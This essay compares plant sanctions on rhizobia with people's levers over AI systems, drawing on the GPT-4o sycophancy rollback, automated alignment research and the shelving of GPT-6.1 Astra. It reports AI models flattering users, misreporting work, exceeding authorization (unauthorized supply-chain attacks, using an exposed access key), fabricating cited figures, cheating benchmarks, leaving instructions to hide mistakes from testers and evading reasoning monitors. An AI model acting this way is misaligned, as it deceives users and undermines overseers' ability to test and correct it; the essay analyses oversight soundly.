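# How people can sanction AI systems, and what happens when they cannot judge the work

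## Host sanctions in nature and the human levers that resemble them

A host sanction occurs when a host responds to a partner's low contribution in a way that lowers the partner's survival or reproduction. The term comes from the biology of mutualisms, relationships between two species that benefit both. Legumes such as peas and soybeans have this kind of relationship with rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in small swellings on the roots called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. When a nodule stops delivering nitrogen, the plant cuts the nodule's supplies, and the bacteria inside leave fewer descendants.

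People are in a similar position toward artificial intelligence. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts by training the model on data. The developer then runs many copies of the model for users. Training and running a model take chips, electricity, money and human work, so people have several levers, or ways to make an AI system or its developer lose something. Retraining changes a model's weights so that it behaves differently. Deployment withdrawal means cancelling a model's release, suspending the model or retiring it. Compute allocation means deciding which models and training runs receive computing power. Market exit happens when users or buyers abandon a product, or when an authority bars it from a market.

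*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) take the comparison with biology further, using mathematical models in which human rewards and penalties help determine which AI systems spread. Such penalties favour useful AI only if people correctly judge its contribution, meaning what the work is worth to the people it serves, not how good it looks to them. People have a harder task than a soybean plant, whose response tracks the nitrogen it needs, because they have to assess advice, software and mathematical proofs that they may be unable to check.

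### The soybean experiment

The conversion, which biologists call fixing nitrogen, takes the bacteria a lot of energy. *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis* (Porter, Dupin and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for each molecule of nitrogen gas. A bacterium could use that energy for its own growth. Since one plant usually carries several unrelated strains, a strain that fixes nothing can live off a plant that the other strains keep supplied. *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues, 2002) modelled two explanations of why rhizobia still fix nitrogen that don't involve sanctions: that fixation helps related bacteria in the nearby soil, and that a bigger plant has more to give back. The results counted against both.

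In 2003 Toby Kiers, Ford Denison and two colleagues tested the sanctions explanation on soybeans. A strain that fixes no nitrogen may differ from a working strain in other ways, so they used one strain throughout and reduced fixation in some nodules by changing the air. Some nodules received a normal mixture of 80% nitrogen and 20% oxygen. For others, the researchers replaced the nitrogen with argon, an inert gas. This left about 0.03% nitrogen and, by their estimate, cut fixation to about 1% of normal.

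They did this to whole plants, to one half of a divided root system, and to single nodules, each paired with a nodule of equal size on the same plant. The idle bacteria multiplied less than the working ones, although they had energy to spare and should have multiplied faster if the plant did nothing. Their reproductive success fell by about 50%, and bacteria from the working nodules also survived better in sand over the following five months. The plant made the idle nodules less permeable to oxygen within 48 hours, and the oxygen level inside them fell. Working nodules also ended up heavier than idle ones.

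One rival explanation is that bacteria in argon ran short of nitrogen for their own growth, but Kiers and her colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple during the ten-day single-nodule test. In *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*, UC Davis' announcement of the study, Denison said that soybeans "selectively reward or punish" their bacteria according to the nitrogen they provide. The evidence on mechanism is a little weaker than his statement suggests. Porter and colleagues note that the nitrogen-fixing enzyme keeps consuming resources in argon and produces hydrogen instead, so the treatment only imperfectly mimics a strain that fixes little nitrogen. They also note that nobody has shown that the drop in oxygen directly caused the lower bacterial numbers.

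### Four conditions for a working sanction

The experiment suggests that any sanction needs four conditions. The host must be able to tell its partners apart by how much they contribute. It must also control something they need, they must be unable to get it elsewhere, and withholding it must lower their reproduction. If any of these conditions fails, a partner that stops contributing saves effort and loses nothing relative to the others.

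A legume can tell partners apart more easily because each nodule is a separate compartment, which the plant can treat differently from the others whichever bacteria are inside. In partner choice, the host selects partners beforehand by their signals, whereas a sanction depends on what they have delivered. Signals can be misleading. Porter and colleagues report that rhizobia can evolve to give less while still producing the signals of better strains, and that legumes form nodules about as readily with mutants that fix no nitrogen as with strains that do.

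Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, reason that sanctions must respond even to small differences if a slightly worse partner can benefit from holding back. Peas seem to do this only by comparison, so a mediocre strain is fairly safe unless the plant also has a better one. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave plants pairs of strains, including a mutant that fixes nitrogen at about 30% of the normal rate. The mutant's nodules held fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant also had the normal strain than when the other strain fixed nothing. In *Managing Friends and Foes*, another study of peas, working nodules grew 21% larger than idle ones when each plant had a single strain. When plants had both, the working nodules grew a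 further 35% and the idle ones shrank by 20%.

Soybeans control something their bacterial partners need by regulating how much oxygen enters the nodule. Whether withholding oxygen affects the bacteria's reproduction is less obvious. In peas, the bacteria that fix nitrogen swell into a form that can no longer reproduce, and only their undifferentiated neighbours return to the soil. Starving the swollen cells alone would not directly affect the next generation. After 28 days, Underwood and colleagues found that sanctioned nodules had fewer swollen cells and smaller reproductive cells, but no fewer reproductive cells. Earlier work with the same strains found that the number of reproductive cells had fallen steeply by day 56.

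A rhizobium in a nodule also has only one supplier. Mohseni ties sanctions to leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it, and shows that a supplier gains nothing from being needed if an identical supplier is available. Leverage from withholding requires a chokepoint, an input that one supplier or coalition controls and that the other side cannot buy elsewhere. A partner can also escape this leverage by learning to supply itself.

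These conditions leave out the host's own losses, which determine whether it can bear to impose a sanction. Porter and colleagues' criteria for host control include that the plant should do little damage to its own tissue. The losses also depend on how precisely the plant can target a sanction. More than 20% of nodules can contain several strains, and in pea nodules that held a good strain and an idle one, Underwood and colleagues found that the plant had sanctioned the whole nodule. This keeps the idle strain from escaping sanctions by sharing a nodule with the good one, but the plant loses whatever the good strain was supplying.

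### The levers compared

Mohseni uses "sanction" for any loss to a misaligned AI variant, whether it comes from monitors, developers who retire the variant, or customers who stop using it. The table sorts the human levers by the features that matter in the nodule.

| Lever | Who holds it | What evidence triggers it | Who loses what | How finely people can aim it | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
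| Retraining | The developer, or anyone else who has the weights | Complaints, test results, records of bad behaviour | The model loses a behaviour; the developer pays for staff and computing time | At one behaviour, though others may shift with it | Yes, if the developer kept the old weights |
| Deployment withdrawal | The developer | Failed safety tests, incidents, low use relative to running costs | All copies of the model stop; the developer loses income and users lose the product | At one model, with its good and bad behaviour together | Yes, while the weights exist, though some users will have moved on |
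| Compute allocation | The developer's managers; chip and cloud suppliers; investors; governments | Results of earlier training runs, expected income, safety incidents | A future model loses training time; the developer loses ground to rivals | At one training run from inside the company; from outside, usually at the whole company | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Market exit | Users, business customers, public authorities | Their own experience, price, news about the developer, official findings | The developer loses income and data from use; customers lose a tool | At a product or a company | Customers can return and authorities can lift a ban, but contracts and habits slow this down |

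The developer holds most of the levers for sanctioning an AI system. Only the developer can retrain or withdraw a closed model, and it decides how to divide its computing power. A soybean plant responds to nitrogen, which benefits it directly, whereas a developer benefits from income, and a model can earn well while doing its users little good. The lever that ordinary users hold themselves is market exit, but when someone cancels a subscription, the company learns that something was wrong and very little about what.

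The triggers in the table, such as test scores, complaints and usage figures, are only indirect signs of contribution. Some are better signs than others, and a model can improve them without improving its work.

People can reverse some sanctions more easily than plants can. A model's weights are files, so a developer that has stored them can restore a retired model exactly. This should make people more willing to act on uncertain evidence, at least when the sanction is retraining or withdrawal. Restricting a company's compute is harder to undo when companies are racing each other. Its effect also depends on who imposes the restriction. A company refused by one cloud supplier may rent from another, but it would have more trouble getting around a government or coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips.

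### Who bears the sanction

When a soybean sanctions a nodule, the bacteria inside it bear the loss. With AI, the sanctioned partner could be a single running copy, a model family or the company that built the model, and penalizing one may not affect the others.

Lo and Zhao treat an "AI instance" as the individual, defined as a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share an inherited policy form a lineage, or model family, whose models share weights or a training recipe. Reproduction refers to the instances that continue into the next cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between a few months and a year. Shutting down one running copy is therefore hardly a sanction, because the next copy starts from the same weights. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's report that in September 2026 it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes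 problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Stopping one of them would have harmed the model family about as much as the death of a single swollen cell harms a pea's bacteria.

The model family is the better counterpart of a bacterial strain. Retraining and withdrawal can reach all its copies, and they affect future models if they keep the next one from inheriting a fault it would otherwise have had. If a developer retires a model but trains its successor on the same data by the same method, the behaviour that prompted the retirement can return. Traits also pass between families. *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Boudry and Friederich, points out that innovations spread so freely across AI lineages that the lines of descent become tangled, which makes selection less effective. If several companies have adopted a technique that makes models flatter their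 users, withdrawing one of those models does very little to reduce flattery overall.

The developer bears a loss in every row of the table. It can also foresee a loss and change course, so it is the party that a threat can influence. Mohseni observes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the people who control it are the other party in the relationship. But a sanction on a company affects the model only through the company's decisions. A developer that is losing customers may fix the fault that drove them away. It may also cut prices, advertise more, or train the model to make a better impression. Many developers run several model families, so the loss can fall on one that had nothing to do with the complaint.

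### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper against Dan Hendrycks's argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could expose AI systems to natural selection, which could leave the most influential of them with selfish tendencies. They accept that the development of AI can meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. But they argue that one cannot infer from these conditions what sort of creature will result. Dog breeding also meets them, and breeders have made many dogs the opposite of selfish by selecting for meekness and obedience and by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding.

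A species is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI is still domesticated. People decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Boudry and Friederich give the example of GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small variations and competing against other language models.

If they are right, "sanction" may seem the wrong word. A breeder who stops breeding from a bad-tempered dog is not responding to a partner in a bargain. On this view, the AI also has no stake in the outcome, so retiring a model would not punish it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which cites Boudry and Friederich, argues that nothing in the selective pressures or learning algorithms that shape AI would make it want to establish control and eliminate rivals. Organisms acquired such drives by competing for resources, whereas people select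 AI for being useful.

Rhizobia are a counterexample to most of this. They have no stake either, in the sense of caring what happens to them, but the plant's response still works because fewer of them leave the idle nodule. Lo and Zhao argue that AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copying can likewise become more common without any intention to reproduce. Suppose a developer tests two variants of a model, discards one and builds the next generation from the other. The discarded variant's way of answering becomes rarer, whether or not the variant cared about being discarded. Mohseni therefore counts guided selection by developers as a sanction, while granting that it is more like domestication than natural selection.

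This reply gives up deterrence, because a system with no concern for its own future cannot adjust its conduct to avoid a penalty. The sanction has to work by changing which models people copy next. That also requires new models to inherit traits from the ones they are copied from, and Boudry and Friederich fairly point out that engineers sometimes replace a design wholesale. In that case, the designers may or may not learn from the withdrawn model, and withdrawing it only faintly resembles a plant's sanction against a root nodule.

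Whether AI systems lack any stake is also disputed. The argument from instrumental convergence is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, whether or not it evolved. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their paper; in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objected that it rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are related. If the argument holds, an AI that understood how people select among models could hide whatever they select against. Boudry and Friederich agree that an already selfish system that understood this would try to subvert its domestication, but they think the scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That seems right as a criticism of Hendrycks, though it offers little reassurance to someone who has to evaluate such a system.

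Human control over reproduction does not guarantee a good result either. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also quote Darwin on the limits of breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." For AI developers, the most visible trait is whether users like the answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes AI selected for usefulness as submissive and sycophantic, and identifies the danger as conversations that reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions. A developer that selects models by user approval will get models that please users, and must find another way to check whether they help.

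## Retraining: the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them too much. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from 29 April, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By then the company was already removing the update, which it had finished releasing on 25 April.

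### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

Such an update combines many small changes to training, which OpenAI often tests separately first. The April changes involved fresher data, the chatbot's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A reward signal is a score for an answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe.

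A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so adding the thumbs ratings seemed reasonable, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each of the changes had looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company calls this an early assessment, and neither post reports a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

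Before the release, the update did well in automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the trial users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

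The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. A model trained to earn more approval will probably get better ratings whether or not its advice has improved. The testers at least compared the model with a separate standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

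### How OpenAI reversed the update

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. This reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

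Retraining had therefore caused the fault, and after about four days OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT by restoring earlier weights that it had kept. OpenAI also lost any useful changes in the update, because a full rollback cannot separate them from the harmful ones. Users received bad advice in the meantime, and neither post estimates how many acted on it.

OpenAI also changed how it decides on releases, promising to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. The software developer Simon Willison criticized the company's first post as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI kept GPT-4o in use and retired it later, as the next section describes.

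### How approval becomes behaviour

Training on human approval is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first rate a set of answers, or say which of two answers they prefer. Asking people about every answer in training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The main model then answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the main model produces more of anything that raises the predicted rating, whether it makes the answers better or only makes people like them.

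*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score it gets in training. The training score imitates the person's rating, so it repeats the person's mistakes. Training on these ratings improves correctness as long as people give correct answers higher ratings. When approval and correctness differ, training favors the answers people approve of, because the score measures only approval.

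In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.53. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. The order changes at 40%. Starting from 10%, two adjustments that each raised the share by 20 points would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery. OpenAI has not said what weights it used, but its account of changes that did harm only in combination fits this pattern.

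Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's comparisons skews the learned reward and then the model's behaviour. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve sycophancy, because raters must reduce a complicated judgment to a single choice, and agreement with the user is a simple feature that survives the reduction. That may be true of preference data alone, but it is less convincing as a claim about training in general, since OpenAI's primary reward signal had apparently kept sycophancy down until the company weakened its influence.

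Training a model to stop a behaviour can also lead it to hide the behaviour instead.

### How people rate flattering answers

The best evidence on what people reward comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models on requests for advice and found that the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of requests came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a case in which somebody had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

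Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them, as the community had, that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

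Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, a difference of half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. They trusted the flattering model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Yet it gave them worse help with their conflicts, if one accepts that people who may be at fault should consider making amends. After the live chat, they were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those given critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering ones.

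The live chat is weaker evidence that people prefer flattery than it first appears. The critical version condemned people whatever they described, so some participants probably received unfair criticism and had good reason to mark it down. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design had no neutral condition. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence, because there the critical reply matched what most people thought, and participants still preferred the flattering one. Participants said they would return, but nobody measured whether they did.

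A developer could make a model noticeably more flattering even if no single user strongly prefers flattery, because training applies even a one-point difference in ratings to every answer on which people would give such a rating. The flattery also predated the thumbs signal. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the April update, so OpenAI's rollback probably returned users to a model that flattered them less than the April version but still more than another person would have.

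### Whether training makes raters worse

Cheng and colleagues measured what people reward but did not train a model on the result. Wen and colleagues had tried such training in 2024, using small models that answered questions about long texts and wrote programs. They then had people judge the output from before and after training. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, while ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

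After training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the work was hardly any more correct. Their error rate in judging the programs rose from 31% to 46%, and on one set of questions about texts, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. If this were a general result, retraining would damage the judgment that the next round depends on.

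In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original paper's code that had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, the evidence for the original claim disappeared. They reran only that one, so the claim is now unproven but not refuted. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

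*Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately supports that general point. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). This is evidence that training on approval can increase both approval and misleading language, but it doesn't show whether people became worse at catching errors.

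### When AI does the retraining

OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals, weighed the tests and ordered the rollback of the GPT-4o update. AI systems can now do some of this work. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a post on whether models could help to align themselves, or make their behaviour match what people intend. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced ten faults in other models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, unsupported claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

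For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small, openly available model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger model. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result a method had covered:

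closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, so that a method could not score well by improving results on some benchmarks but not others. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

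Claude found a method that passed these checks for every fault, and Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best-scoring methods also improved all ten results on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. They also ran conversations with Petri, a tool that simulates situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, and found improvement for almost every fault.

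The comparison with human researchers is less impressive than Anthropic's chart suggests. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and six people's proposals closed an average of 20%, but Anthropic describes Claude's method as 20% better than the best of those proposals. The people also could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upwards. They see the comparison mainly as evidence for having AI find promising methods and people refine them.

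People still had important control, because they chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules. Claude proposed and ran the methods, checked the code for rule-breaking beforehand and searched the records for cheating afterwards. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had rerun an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, while others had imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 methods was among those the researchers reported. But a reviewer from the same model family as the agent may miss what the agent misses, and Anthropic warns that its monitoring works partly because Claude's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning.

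Anthropic also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrain an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Petri had served as an independent check in the main experiments, but the 65% comes from the same kind of Petri test that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results on. OpenAI's user trial had a similar weakness.

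The choice of tests matters even when an agent follows every rule. Anthropic's blog first titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers already know how to measure. The small-model experiments on sycophancy measured whether a model gave up a true statement when the user disagreed. Cheng and colleagues point out that tests of factual agreement miss a broader tendency to approve of whatever the user has done, which was closer to the problem with GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI's release process tested for neither. An automated researcher working only from the company's tests would have had no sycophancy score to improve. The one warning before release came from people who had spent time talking to the model.

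## Withdrawal: the retirement of GPT-4o and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

People went on using GPT-4o after OpenAI rolled back the flattering update. The company later withdrew the whole model twice, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to customers. Users fought the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. They could hardly have asked OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because testers were far more likely than users to notice its faults.

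### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model returned for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to its people-pleasing manner.

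OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said this on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users choose a friendlier tone. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let OpenAI focus on the models most people used. The announcement did not mention flattery or any other safety problem.

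OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but software developers could still use it through the API, the interface that connects other programs to a model (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the models meant to make up for the loss, from ChatGPT on 11 March.

The 0.1% figure measures how many people chose GPT-4o, not how much it helped them. It still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If only paying subscribers could still select the model, its share among people who could choose it was higher.

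The users' protest is also weak evidence of contribution, because people rated flattery highly in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Someone who missed GPT-4o might have lost a good writing partner or a source of praise, and OpenAI could not tell which from a complaint about lost warmth. Either way, users had to rebuild their habits and ways of working around a different model, and the final announcement gave them 15 days to do it.

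The protest delayed the retirement by about six months and influenced the design of the next models, probably because the protesters were paying customers who could leave. Once most of them had moved to newer models, OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o with much less risk to its income. By then the company had also tried to give the successors GPT-4o's most popular trait, so the retirement, unlike a plant's sanction, did little to make that trait rarer.

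### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers. The model was meant to handle complicated tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

In some internal tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done, and OpenAI judged it more deceptive than its predecessor. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal, which broke the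 story, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. Without the names and scores, outsiders cannot tell how large the decline was.

OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. Jain also described a trade-off, since the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. An agent that persists through obstacles is more useful when the obstacle is a software bug, but more dangerous when it is a deliberate restriction. OpenAI gave up a more capable model because it could not yet separate these two kinds of persistence well enough.

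GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, set a low standard for staying within scope. Before its release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran it through simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, meaning that it attacked a target through software the target relied on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued after explicit instructions that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

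### How much the model family lost

OpenAI kept the base model, which comes from the earlier, general stage of training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would use the same base for future versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the faults, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. The model family therefore lost one finished version and some time.

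OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only 50 days after the cancellation, and presented it as its most capable model for complex professional projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model also beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI also kept the "6.1" label. Its *Deployment safety* lists a safety document for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, published as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra.

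Whether discarding only the finished version works as a sanction depends on where its faults came from. The next version may well inherit faults that came from the base model. It need not inherit faults from the last stage of training, unless the company keeps rewarding completed tasks in the same way.

According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may well still be more honest than the cancelled model. But its release shows that OpenAI would accept some decline in honest reporting, so the shelving did not set a rule that each model must be at least as honest as the last.

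GPT-5.6 Sol had also overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI released it, noting that the absolute rate was low. Between that decision and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident probably made the company less tolerant of agents that exceed their authority, although OpenAI has not said that it affected the decision to shelve Astra.

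### What testers could see and users could not

Users of GPT-4o noticed its tone within a few messages, but a false report of completed work looks just like a true one. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a model was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. The model used an exposed access key it had found, without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. A person reading the answer would have seen plausible numbers with a citation, while a tester with a record of the model's actions could see that it had invented them.

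Testers can also examine far more work than any one user can. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take real conversations with the current model and have the new model respond instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in 0.251% of cases involving coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and ...". Examples included inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

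That is about one task in 400. If each task carries the same independent risk, the chance that somebody who assigns 20 tasks will get at least one such result is

1 − (1 − 0.00251)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. A developer that replayed 100,000 tasks would expect about 250 cases. Most users would have no reason to complain, and some of those affected would never find out. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and waited for users to object, it would have learned much less about the model's honesty than its tests had already told it.

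Tests can also miss problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. Engadget reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol also repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes and odd behaviour from testers.

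The difficulty grew with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the passages of the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, this model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He concludes that similar test scores now mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible, but it depends on how often recognizing a test makes a model behave better. If it often does, a developer that withdraws models based on test results will tend to keep the ones that are best at recognizing tests.

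### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A withdrawal can also begin outside the company. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

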